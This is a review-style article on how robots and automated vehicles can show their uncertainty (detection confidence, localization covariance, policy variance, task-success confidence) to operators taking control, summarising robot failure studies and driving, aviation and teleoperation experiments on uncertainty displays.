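# Displaying robot perception and policy uncertainty to operators taking control

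## What can a robot tell an incoming operator about its own uncertainty?

Autonomous robots often have a person on standby. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its surroundings and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. When that capacity runs out, control passes to a person in a handover, and that person may have little idea what the robot was doing. An uncertainty display is any visual, audible or tactile signal of how unsure the automation is, such as a percentage beside an object on a screen, an ellipse around the robot on a map, or a vibration in a control handle. Many robots already compute such quantities for their own software, but the quantities measure different things, and an operator who mistakes one for another may fix the wrong fault.

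### A robot stops beside a shelf

A mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a wheeled base, drives to a storeroom shelf to fetch a mug but stops half a meter away with its arm still folded. An operator in another building receives a takeover request, an alert to assume control. Three explanations fit what the operator sees. The object detector, the program that finds things in camera images, may have missed the mug behind a box. The robot's estimate of its own position may be wrong, and it has parked in front of the neighboring bay. Or the detector and position estimate may both be right, but the mug is lying on its side in a pose that never came up in the robot's training.

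Real systems fail in all three ways. *BINDER* (2025) lists the failures in 120 trials of its mobile manipulation system: navigation failed in 6, the robot reached the right area but did not detect the object in 3, it found no valid grasp in 2, and it attempted a grasp and failed in 7. Another 8 trials failed later, when the robot tried to place the object. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes 25.9% of 81 failed episodes to navigation and base positioning, 53.1% to local manipulation and the rest to task planning. A wrong position can also cause what looks like a problem with an unfamiliar grasp. *MoTo* (2025) reports that localization errors made a robot stop in a different place each time, so its arm controller had to work from viewpoints it handled badly.

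The right response depends on why the robot stopped. If the detector missed the mug, the operator can point it out. If the position is wrong, the operator should correct it before anything moves, because an arm that reaches for the wrong bay may hit the shelf. If the grasp is unfamiliar, the operator can steer the arm by hand. So in the first seconds the operator has to notice what is there, understand the cause of the stop, anticipate what will happen if the robot resumes, and act.

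The first three of these steps make up situation awareness: perceiving what is present, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley arranged them as three levels, each depending on the one below. At the shelf, level 1 is seeing the box, the folded arm and the bay number. Level 2 is realizing that the bay number does not match the order. Level 3 is foreseeing the collision. Remote work makes even level 1 hard. Remote operators of automated vehicles, for example, see the scene only through sensors and a screen, and with a delay (*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, 2023).

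Video does not always show why a robot failed. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated thousands of failures with causes they had chosen, then trained classifiers to identify the cause from different sensors. When the robot could not find its object, classifiers using camera images identified the cause with an accuracy of 0.91, and a single frame from before the attempt was enough. When the object slipped out of the gripper, no image classifier exceeded 0.55, compared with about 0.35 for guessing, while force readings from the wrist and gripper allowed an accuracy of 0.99. Pathak and Krishna note that part of this difference comes from their design, since they varied grip force, weight and friction, which a camera cannot see. They also tested classifiers rather than people. Even so, an operator who watches only the video may lack the information needed to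 identify the cause. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes the requirement that, after a failure, the robot's data must let the operator find evidence for or against each cause and so choose a safe course of action.

### Four signals and where they come from

Detection confidence is the score that an object detector attaches to each object it reports. In the common design that *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes, the network draws a box and outputs an objectness score $o$, its estimate that the box holds any object at all, together with a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$. The confidence is their product for the likeliest class:

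$$s = o \times \max_c p_c$$

With $o = 0.8$ and a probability of 0.7 for "mug", the screen shows their product, 0.56. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes that detectors by default output a score only for the most likely class, so the operator cannot see that "bowl" was the runner-up.

Newer detectors accept any written description and compute the score differently, as the similarity $s = \cos(v, t)$ between a numerical summary $v$ of the image region and another, $t$, of the text. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) argues that it is wrong to read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the detection is correct, as users tend to do. Software also normally hides every detection below some cutoff. In the paper's example, a cutoff of 0.3 removes small objects that the detector had boxed correctly with scores of 0.08,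 0.11 and 0.09. The mug that seemed to be missed may therefore have been detected and then hidden. If the detector never proposed a box for it, there is no confidence score to show, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) observes. An operator who sees only a bare image of the shelf can't tell which of these happened.

Localization uncertainty is the robot's own estimate of how far its computed position may be from its true one. It usually takes the form of a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance along each axis and the way errors on different axes go together; on a map it appears as an ellipse. The standard method for updating it is the Kalman filter, which alternates two steps. *BLT* (2026), a paper on planning robot routes, writes them in a form equivalent to

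$$\Sigma^{-}_k = \Sigma_{k-1} + Q \qquad\qquad \Sigma_k = \left((\Sigma^{-}_k)^{-1} + R^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $Q$ is the variance that movement adds and $R$ is the variance of a sensor reading. If the standard deviation along one axis is 2 cm, the variance is 4 cm². Driving to the shelf adds $Q$ = 5 cm², which makes 9 cm², or a standard deviation of 3 cm. A landmark sighting with $R$ = 9 cm² then reduces the variance to 4.5 cm², or a standard deviation of about 2.1 cm.

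Neither formula contains the actual error. If the software mistakes the upright of bay 7 for that of bay 6, the variance shrinks just as it would after a correct match, and the operator sees a small ellipse around the wrong place. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2026) describes a well-known version of this problem, the false loop closure, in which the software wrongly matches the current view to a place it mapped earlier and can become overconfident in the resulting position.

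Policy uncertainty concerns the next action. A policy is the controller that turns observations into movements, and in recent robots it is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Many VLAs output the motions as plain numbers with no probability attached. Engineers get around this by producing several candidate actions for the same moment and measuring how much they differ. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take $K$ candidates, each a plan of $H$ steps with $d$ numbers per step (position, rotation, gripper), and average the variance across candidates:

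$$u = \frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_k\left[a^{(k)}_{h,j}\right]$$

If all the candidates agree, $u$ is zero. It has no natural upper end, and nothing in the formula turns it into a percentage.

The fourth signal, task-success confidence, is an estimated probability that the current attempt will succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define it as the probability of eventual success given what the robot has observed so far and the action it has chosen. Their way of reading it out works for VLAs that build each action from discrete tokens, for example one token per dimension of movement. The network gives every possible token a probability and picks the highest, and the confidence is the mean of those winning probabilities:

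$$c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k p^{(d)}_k$$

Zollo and Zemel acknowledge that training ties these probabilities to the immediate action, not to the outcome of the whole attempt. They therefore use the mean probability as a proxy for success and test how well the proxy works.

In the shelf example, a robot in front of the wrong bay may produce ten nearly identical reaches, so its policy uncertainty is low even though it has no chance of fetching the mug. The operator therefore needs a separate signal for the likely outcome. *LM-X* (2026) presents a VLA that outputs both an action uncertainty and a measure of task progress, and treats neither as a direct probability of failure. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a robot can also be unsure what an object is and still be physically able to do the job.

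The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a scheme by Endsley and Debra Jones that assigns one kind of uncertainty to each level of situation awareness: uncertainty in the data, in the system's interpretation of the data, and in its projection of what comes next. A fourth kind, decision uncertainty, is the likelihood that a chosen course of action brings the desired result. Task-success confidence is clearly of this last kind. Detection confidence belongs mostly with interpretation, because a classification algorithm produces it. Policy uncertainty has no obvious place in the scheme, and it is probably the hardest of the four signals for an operator to interpret.

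### Noise in the data and gaps in training

A wide spread of candidate actions can arise in two ways. The first is through variability in the training data, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. If the people who demonstrated the task grasped upright mugs sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim, a policy that learned from them will propose both, so the spread is large even though either grasp would work. More demonstrations of the same sort won't reduce it. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data hardly constrain what the policy does. If no demonstration covers a mug on its side, for example, a second policy with the same training might handle that mug differently. Adding relevant demonstrations reduces this kind of uncertainty.

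The total variance of an action $a$ splits into these two parts. If $\theta$ stands for the network's internal settings, or weights, and the training data leave a range of settings plausible, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid \theta)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\left[\mathbb{E}(a \mid \theta)\right]$$

The first term is the scatter within one network, averaged over networks. The second is the disagreement between networks. Engineers see mostly the first when they run a single policy repeatedly with fresh random noise. They can see the second by training an ensemble of separate policies and comparing their outputs, but this takes a lot of computation with large models. Lee and Har use a substitute that takes less. They hold the random noise fixed and compare the original network, which alone controls the robot, with four copies whose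 weights they have changed slightly at random.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure how far the present situation lies from the training demonstrations in the policy's internal representation, without comparing actions. The score is close to zero near a demonstrated case and approaches one far from every demonstration. Their experiments, all in simulation, also show that the two kinds of uncertainty are easily mistaken for each other. When seven of ten tasks had no demonstrations, the scatter from a single policy tracked the number of demonstrations per task fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some, that correlation fell to 0.21, while an ensemble's score still had a correlation of 0.82.

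This distinction matters to the operator because a robot choosing between two good grasps needs a small correction or no help at all, while a robot facing a mug unlike any in its training may need someone to take control of the arm. Unfamiliar conditions don't always make the policy fail, however. Among the changes to the scene or input that one of Keller and colleagues' scores detected almost every time, some lowered the policy's success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made it fail completely. They also computed separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the robot's joint state. They suggest that these scores could direct help, for instance toward checking the wrist camera or rewording the instruction, but no operator has tried this yet.

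### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so that a robot which reports 80% succeeds on 80% of those attempts. Discrimination is how well a score separates failing attempts from successful ones. A score can have either without the other. Suppose the robot makes ten attempts to lift the mug and six succeed, and two confidence scores accompany them:

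| | Six attempts that succeed | Four attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 60% each time | 60% each time |
| Score B | 95% each time | 90% each time |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the attempts succeed, but it is 60% for every attempt and so can't help an operator decide which ones to interrupt. Score B ranks every success above every failure, but it gives a 90% chance of success to attempts that all fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Score A has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and score B has the maximum of 1.

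Score B is easier to repair. Zollo and Zemel test a standard correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success on a set of past attempts, and this could bring B's numbers closer to the robot's real success rate. It can't help A, because it gives equal scores the same corrected value. An operator who sees an uncorrected "90%" from score B for the first time, with no past attempts to compare it to, has every reason not to intervene.

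The two properties do not apply equally to all four signals. For a position estimate, calibration means that the true position falls inside a 95% ellipse 95% of the time. A raw spread of actions is not a probability, so it can discriminate but cannot be calibrated until someone maps it onto success rates. Most experiments with human operators take place in driving simulators, where the researchers script the uncertainty signal to match what the automation is about to do. These experiments therefore measure what people can do with an accurate score, but do not test whether a learned robot policy can supply one.

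### Showing, asking and switching

A robot can show its uncertainty to a person, use it to trigger a request for help, or use it to shift control automatically. Studies of uncertainty often mix these uses.

Displaying uncertainty leaves the judgment to the operator. The National Academies committee distinguishes real-time displays from explanations given afterward. It believes that people deciding under time pressure will rely mainly on the displays, while explanations help them understand the system better the next time. An operator at the shelf can immediately use an uncertainty ellipse that covers two bays, and can read a log of how the estimate drifted later.

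A trigger reduces an uncertainty estimate to a yes or a no, and the operator may never see the number. For example, a failure detector is a program that watches a robot policy and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. Lee and Har average the last five values of their score and set the threshold from successful runs. Because a threshold can be set anywhere on the scale, the important property is discrimination, or how well the score separates failures from successes.

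Pathak and Krishna derive a threshold from costs instead, and their rule does need a true probability. Let $p$ be the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and asking a person costs 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. The expected cost is then $11 - 10p$ for acting alone and $6 - 1.5p$ for asking, so the robot should ask whenever $p$ is below about 0.59. If asking costs only 1 unit, the threshold rises to 0.82, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. An overconfident robot would ask too rarely under this rule.

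Even a well-timed request for help is useful only if the helper can do better than the robot. Keller and colleagues handed the most uncertain situations to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. This didn't improve results where both policies failed or where the first would have succeeded anyway. The stronger policy also started each task from the beginning, whereas a person who takes over mid-task has to continue from where the robot stopped.

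Automatic switching takes the decision away from the operator, at least at first, but it can be combined with a display. *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) turns off a robot's automatic guidance when the variance of its perception passes a threshold, and shows the operator that variance. If people do better with such a combined system than with no uncertainty information, the gain may come from the switching, the display or both. Finding out which requires a comparison that removes one of them.

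## Do uncertainty displays make takeovers in cars and aircraft safer?

In several simulator experiments, people kept a larger safety margin when the automation failed if they could see how uncertain it was. Other experiments found no benefit, or measured only where people looked and what they thought of the display. It is also not entirely clear why the displays helped, because a displayed confidence level that drops before every failure also gives people more warning.

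### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can disturb the airflow until the aircraft stalls and loses lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network decision aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence in its own performance.

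The pilots with updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals may be the most useful finding for operators who take over a problem from a machine, because an operator who knows that a diagnosis was uncertain has a reason to abandon it early.

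Both groups knew that the aid could err, so the benefit came from the updates rather than from a general warning about reliability. The experiment is good evidence that updated confidence information helps people use advice, but only indirect evidence about handovers, because the aid advised pilots who were dealing with the ice themselves.

### An uncertain face and seven bars

Driving researchers often measure safety by time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit the object ahead if neither changed speed. The smallest value during a takeover shows how close the driver came to a crash.

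Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple symbol of uncertainty. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, a University of Toronto thesis, describes it as a cartoon face with a questioning look. The face appeared on the dashboard three seconds before the cruise control reached a situation it might mishandle. Only some of these situations required the driver to act. With the face, the minimum time to collision was 1.1 seconds longer on average. Drivers also trusted and accepted the system more, and understood better that it could fail.

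A plain warning might have had much the same effect. Hopkins also cites a 2014 experiment by Naujoks and Neukum in which a simple alert, given only two seconds before a failure, increased the time to collision and reduced how much drivers needed to brake.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a display that stayed on throughout the drive in a car that controlled its own speed and steering. According to Hopkins, a column of seven bars on the dashboard emptied as visibility outside got worse, and a red marker beside the second bar showed where the system could no longer guarantee its performance. Drivers with the bars took over significantly faster than drivers without them. They also trusted the automation less, yet they did better at a secondary task, which suggests they watched the road less.

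Trust rose with the face and fell with the bars, but both groups handled failures better. Hopkins suggests that drivers who can check a continuous display feel able to look away because they expect more than three seconds' notice. That can't be the whole explanation, since drivers in a 2015 study by Stockert, Richardson and Lienkamp also had a continuous display and spent less time on the secondary task. Their display was a three-color bar showing the cruise control's confidence, and they braked about four seconds sooner when the cruise control failed.

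### The heartbeat experiment

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, measured trust, gaze, awareness and driving in the same people. Thirty-four drivers sat in a mock-up car at Loughborough University while the simulated car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. During the drive, they repeatedly judged whether a target was present among distracting items on a tablet. The simulated fog had four densities, with visibility ranging from about 1,000 meters to 91 meters.

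For half of the drivers, the instrument panel showed uncertainty as an animated heart with a number beside it. The number rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen turned red for half a second at each increase. Kunze and colleagues expected people to connect a racing heart with stress. They chose fog because its droplets scatter the laser pulses that some automated cars use to sense their surroundings, and because people new to automated cars would accept it as a reason for uncertainty.

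The automation failed only once, in thick fog at the end of the drive. A stopped vehicle blocked the lane while another vehicle was passing on the right, and a takeover request came seven seconds before a collision would occur. Halfway through the drive, the experimenters had staged the same traffic without the stopped vehicle. They then froze the simulation without warning, blanked the screens and asked four questions about the driving environment, which is a standard test of situation awareness.

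| Measure | With display | Without display | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | Yes |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | Yes |
| Time from request to first driver input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | No |
| Correct answers about the driving environment | 68% | 49% | Yes |
| Self-rated effort (7-point scale) | 5.5 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Self-rated mental demand (7-point scale) | 4.9 | 4.7 | No |
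| Self-rated frustration (7-point scale) | 3.3 | 3.2 | No |

Drivers with the display reacted about as quickly as drivers without it, but swerved less sharply and stayed further from a crash. Forward acceleration, braking and heart rate did not differ significantly. The display therefore seems to have mostly improved what drivers did after they reacted, which fits the idea that they already had some grasp of the situation.

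Each driver contributed only one takeover, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. The 1.1-second difference in time to collision has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, calculated from the test result Kunze and colleagues report. The awareness result is weaker than it looks because they treated the 68 answers per group as independent, although 17 people gave four answers each. All drivers also met the fog conditions in the same order, with the worst at or near the end, so the effects of fog are hard to separate from those of time spent driving.

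The display also had drawbacks. Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. They also completed fewer searches on the tablet than the other group, even in clear air when the display showed its lowest value. Kunze and colleagues suggest replacing it with something that people can notice from the corner of the eye, an idea they pursued in other studies.

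### Does lower trust explain the safer takeovers?

Kunze and colleagues propose that when the displayed uncertainty rises, the driver trusts the automation less, which brings trust closer to what the car can actually do at that moment. The driver then gives less attention to the tablet and more to the road. By the time the takeover request arrives, the driver already knows what is nearby and what is likely to happen, and can choose a safer maneuver. Without the display, a long stretch of faultless driving would build trust and draw the driver's attention away from the road.

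Several of the measurements fit this account. Drivers repeatedly rated, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely. Among drivers with the display, trust fell by about 16 percentage points for each step from clear air to thick fog. Trust hardly changed among drivers without the display, although they could see the same fog through the windscreen.

Gaze changed in a similar way. Kunze and colleagues compared the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, with the 40 clear seconds before that. In the display group, the share of gaze on the road rose by 22 percentage points in the fog, and the share on the tablet fell by the same amount. The other group's gaze did not shift significantly. Across the whole sample, drivers who reported more trust completed more searches on the tablet and checked the road and instruments less often.

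These associations do not show that the fall in trust caused the shift in gaze. The display could have drawn attention directly, since Kunze and colleagues made its screen flash red for that purpose whenever uncertainty rose. In clear air, the display group checked the road and instruments more often and did fewer searches, even though they trusted the car no less than the others did. They may just have been looking up to check the display.

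The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much of the change in search rate trust could explain. Each percentage point of trust was associated with 0.064 more searches per minute. A 16-point fall in trust would predict about one fewer search per minute, but the display group completed about 3.6 fewer for each step of thickening fog. On this estimate, trust accounts for a little over a quarter of the change. The true share could be larger, because a single spoken percentage is a noisy measure of trust and noise weakens the measured association.

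The earlier studies raise another problem for the account. Takeovers improved with both the uncertain face and the seven bars, even though the face increased trust and the bars apparently let drivers watch the road less. The account could still hold if trust only has to rise and fall at the right times, whatever its average level, because an overall trust rating can't show whether trust changed with the risk. But this version is harder to test, and it doesn't explain why drivers would take over faster when they spend less time watching the road.

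In the heartbeat experiment, a car traveling at 70 mph would cover about 220 meters in seven seconds, but visibility was only about 91 meters in the thickest fog. On these figures, nobody could have seen the stopped vehicle when the request came. An attentive driver could still have noticed the fog and the passing vehicle and been ready for trouble. That readiness seems a more plausible explanation of the result than early recognition of the obstacle.

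### Uncertainty or simply more warning?

Hopkins compared an uncertainty display with a takeover request. Her 36 participants, aged 25 to 30, had never used adaptive cruise control or a lane-keeping system. They used both in her simulator, where they still had to supervise the car. A word-matching task on a tablet could distract them, and each participant drove with and without the assigned display.

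Six seconds before the failure, 19 people received a takeover request, which was an icon of hands on a steering wheel with a two-second beep. The other 17 saw seven reliability bars modeled on Helldin and colleagues' design. Five bars were left 26 seconds before the failure, four at 20 seconds and three at 14. At six seconds, the bars fell below a red threshold line and turned orange, and the same beep sounded.

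Some failures had a visible warning sign. At an intersection, the car followed the edge line into a turning lane instead of going straight on. Participants had learned that this might happen. In other failures, the car veered to the right on a straight road without any visible warning sign. The table gives the share of people who took control before the failure began.

| Type of failure | Takeover-request group, without and with display | Reliability-bar group, without and with display |
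|---|---|---|
| Turning lane at an intersection | 5%, 37% | 18%, 94% |
| Sudden veer on a straight road | 0%, 41% | 0%, 82% |

The bars made drivers take over earlier by 1.8 seconds more than the request did at intersections, and by 2.2 seconds more on the straight road, compared with each group's drives without a display. Drivers also steered more steadily with the bars at intersections. On the straight road, how well people drove after taking over did not differ significantly between the two displays.

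The displays did not differ significantly in when people put their hands on the wheel, how much they used the tablet, or how they rated their trust, workload and situation awareness. Compared with driving without a display, the bars increased trust for both kinds of failure. They did not significantly change self-rated situation awareness for either, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that displays work by improving awareness. The bars reduced workload on the straight road, whereas the heartbeat display had increased effort. This difference may be due to the design, because the bars appeared on the main screen close to the tablet and came with a beep, so people had less need to keep checking them.

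Hopkins says that the comparison was unfair to the takeover request. Every drop in reliability led to a failure, so the bars effectively gave people 26 seconds' warning, while the request gave them six. A plain alert 26 seconds ahead might have produced the same result. Taking over early also changed the situation people faced. On the straight road, for example, the car never veered if the driver had already taken control. Steadier steering in those drives shows that people avoided the emergency, which is a real benefit, but not that they handled one better.

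The same question applies to *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025), an online simulation study with 60 people. (Lars Kunze is a different person from Alexander Kunze, who led the heartbeat study.) Some scenarios included an alert about uncertainty before the takeover request. Participants rated those scenarios higher for notice time, preparedness and alert effectiveness, and they better understood why the request came. Trust, fatigue and stress had less influence on the outcomes with an early alert.

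Switching away from a very distracting task remained difficult, and the alert helped only modestly. These results are mainly ratings, so they are weak evidence of how close people would come to a crash. People who receive an extra alert will naturally report that they had more notice. To separate the effect of an earlier alert from that of uncertainty information, an experiment would need a control group that gets an equally early alert without that information, or a display that sometimes drops and recovers without a failure. Hopkins recommends the second for future work.

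### Displays that people ignored or did not want

An experiment with many such rises and falls had a much less favorable result. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) showed 215 people a filmed 14-minute drive through an Australian city as if they were in an automated car. Short documentaries played on a simulated head-up display, which shows images in the driver's view of the road. Participants expected questions about the documentaries afterward and had to click whenever they noticed certain roadside signs.

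The uncertainty values came from eighteen specialists in automated driving rather than from an automated system. The specialists had watched the drive and continuously rated how stable or complex each moment was, and Gerber and colleagues averaged their ratings. For one group of participants, bars beside the film showed the average by growing and changing from green to red. For a second group, a message to check the environment replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a threshold, while the sound continued. A third group had both, and a fourth saw only the films.

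People who saw only the films looked at them for 473 seconds on average. Those who also saw the bars looked for 512 seconds, which was not significantly longer. Interruptions reduced the average to 376 seconds, or 355 when combined with the bars. Both reductions were significant, even when Gerber and colleagues counted only the periods in which the film was playing for everyone. After an interruption, people kept glancing at the road occasionally without being asked.

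Gerber and colleagues go further and warn that the bars alone may have made monitoring worse. In gaze maps of the drive, the group with only the bars appeared to look late at a pedestrian about to step into the road. But this observation came mainly from one researcher's reading of the maps, and the difference in total viewing time could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the bars did not help. It also gives little reason to add bars to the interruptions, since the 22-second difference between the two interruption groups was far from significant.

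More time looking away from the film did not measurably improve the other outcomes. The four groups did not differ significantly in how many signs they noticed, how fast they clicked, what they remembered of the films or how usable they found the system. Gerber and colleagues included the signs mainly to create a competing task, so the signs may be a poor test of awareness. Nobody had to take over during the main drive, so the effect of the interruptions on an actual takeover is unknown.

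Several differences could explain the contrast with the heartbeat experiment. The heartbeat screen flashed when uncertainty rose, and its users had just spent 30 to 40 minutes on practice drives that included emergency maneuvers. Gerber and colleagues' participants had an entertaining film to watch, and they saw the bars turn red repeatedly without any failure, so ignoring the bars had no consequences.

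Drivers may also stop noticing a display after long use. In a simulator study that followed drivers over time, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2017) displayed an automated car's reliability as a horizontal bar in traffic-light colors. Kunze and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people miss changes in a visual display after watching it for a long time. They add that drivers may not be willing to keep making the effort if the car is performing safely. Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020), in *Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations*, give a more mixed account of the same study, in which some participants said they had adapted their activities to the bar and others had not noticed it changing. Large and colleagues did not evaluate the bar further, so their study does not measure how often drivers stop noticing it.

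Hecht and colleagues' own experiment concerned another kind of uncertainty, about when the driver would have to take over. In their simulation at the Technical University of Munich, the car drove without supervision and showed how many minutes remained until then. Traffic can change this estimate, so they added a symbol like a phone's signal-strength icon to show how reliable it was. In a preliminary test, four of five people had thought a vertical bar showed the remaining time, so the team chose the phone icon and added a caption.

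Thirty-two people used the system both with and without the symbol while using a phone or tablet. Half did so in a simulated city and half on a highway. The symbol had no significant effect on acceptance, trust, usability or frustration. Twenty-one people preferred the version without it. Eighteen said the symbol did not help them plan their activities, six said it did, and eight were undecided.

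Half of the participants, 16 people, had noticed that the estimate sometimes jumped up or down. They had the most reason to value the symbol, but only three of them preferred to have it. However, the experiment gave them little use for it. The jumps were only two or three minutes, nobody had a deadline to meet, and the caption was the only spoken or written information about the symbol. Both versions also gave warnings 28, 14 and 7 seconds before each takeover. The study tested whether people found the information worthwhile but did not measure how well they took over, so its result does not show whether the symbol affects safety.

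### A signal that was always right

The two driving experiments with the most favorable results included no failure while the display showed high confidence, a weakness that matters greatly for robots. Kunze and colleagues calculated the displayed heart rate from the visibility in their simulation, and the only failure came when the rate was at its maximum. Hopkins knew when each failure would happen and timed the confidence bars to fall beforehand.

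In the heartbeat experiment, drivers could look up and see the fog that had made the number rise. Being able to check the display in this way probably made it easier to believe. The group without the display saw the same fog but did not adjust their trust, so a display can evidently be useful to people absorbed in a tablet even when it repeats something they could see for themselves.

A visible cause does not seem essential, since Hopkins's bars also led to early takeovers when the car was about to veer on an empty straight road. But people could rely on the bars there only because the bars were always right. An operator looking through the camera of a robot with a learned policy may have neither a visible cause nor a reliable display. The image may show nothing like fog, and the displayed uncertainty may stay low, as with the robot parked at the wrong bay.

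The driving results apply best to robots that, like the car, move at speed under a distracted supervisor and have an uncertainty score known to rise before failures. When a robot stops and waits for help, its operator is under less time pressure, so saving one second matters less than finding out why it stopped. The heartbeat, face and seven-bar displays showed that the automation might fail, but not which part of the system was uncertain.

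## Do they help people who supervise and control robots?

In the driving experiments, a takeover was usually a single event, but the operator of a remote robot may take control and hand it back many times during one job. A confidence display could therefore show both when to step in and when it is safe to return control. In the most informative robot experiment, operators with such a display divided control better between themselves and the robot, but they also worked harder and trusted the robot no more than before.

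### Five boxes in a hallway

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied people operating a real mobile robot whose reliability rose and fell. The same team describes its methods at length in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016).

The robot was about 0.7 meters wide and drove along an 18-meter hallway course with five boxes in its way. The gaps beside the boxes were 0.9 meters wide. Signs on the boxes showed whether to go left, go right or turn around. Each run covered about 61 meters at no more than 0.12 meters per second, so it took at least eight and a half minutes. Operators held a gamepad and watched video from the robot's front and rear cameras.

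Operators could switch between two modes as often as they liked. In the fully autonomous mode, the robot ignored the gamepad and followed its own route. In the robot-assisted mode, it still steered toward that route, but the operator could easily override it. The top speed was the same in both modes.

The researchers told operators that the robot read barcodes on the boxes and might misread them. It actually followed a programmed path, with errors at chosen places. Each operator first completed a fully reliable run, then four more in varying order. The robot was reliable throughout one of these. In the other three, its reliability dropped for about a third of the course, early in one, midway in another and late in the third. Operators lost 20 points out of 100 when the robot passed a box on the wrong side, and they received up to $30 depending on their score and time. They could read the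 signs in the video themselves, so they could catch the robot's errors if they were paying attention.

Some operators also saw an indicator of the robot's confidence, which showed that the robot was working as intended or that its confidence was medium or low. Yanco's slides in *Designing Robots for Humans* list 12 people who drove without the indicator and 16 who drove with it. Half of the 16 had a "semantic" version, with symbols that carry a familiar meaning, and half had a "non-semantic" version, with symbols that do not.

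Operators with the indicator made better use of the two modes, which in this experiment meant relying on autonomy for most of the run and taking over when it became unreliable. They made fewer wrong turns, hit fewer objects, finished sooner and rated their own performance higher. But they also switched modes more often and reported a higher workload. The chapter in Mittu and colleagues describes all these differences as statistically significant.

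The team suspects that workload rose because people had more information to process and reacted to each change in confidence by switching modes aggressively. Better graphics might make the indicator easier to read, but they would not remove the effort of switching modes, and switching seems to be how the indicator helped.

The robot didn't read the barcodes, so the researchers must have scripted its displayed confidence to follow its reliability. The result therefore has the same limit as those of the driving experiments.

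### Better control without more trust

Kunze and colleagues argued that the heartbeat display worked by lowering drivers' trust at the right moments, which returned their attention to the road. The hallway results fit this explanation poorly, because operators with the indicator changed when they took control, but their trust did not differ significantly from that of operators without it. Desai and colleagues conclude that feedback changes how people allocate control independently of trust.

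The team measured trust during the run as well as after it. Every 25 seconds, operators reported whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The team plotted the answers as a curve and used the area under it to measure trust over the whole run. This showed that an early drop in reliability damages trust for longer than a later one and slows its recovery, which questionnaires after the run had not shown. But the area averages trust over the whole run, so if the indicator made trust fall before errors and recover afterward, the two changes could cancel out and the team would see no overall difference.

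The team's simpler explanation for the unchanged trust was that the indicator never showed why the robot was about to make a mistake. If operators had seen, for example, that the robot could not read signs from certain angles, they might have learned when to rely on it. Also, the best the indicator could show was that the robot was working as intended.

People expect such indicators to affect their trust. In a survey by the same team, 355 people rated 28 factors that might influence their trust in a self-driving car, and "existence of error/problem indicators" had the fourth-highest average. The survey did not cover whether an indicator would raise or lower trust. Respondents were also only imagining the car, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how a display affects people in use.

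A report from the same team in the grant database Grantome states that status feedback can improve trust, which conflicts with the published result. The abstract of the 2013 paper, the later chapter and Yanco's slides all describe no increase in trust from feedback, and they discuss the experiment more directly, so they deserve more weight. The grant covered several studies, and the report may be summarizing a different one.

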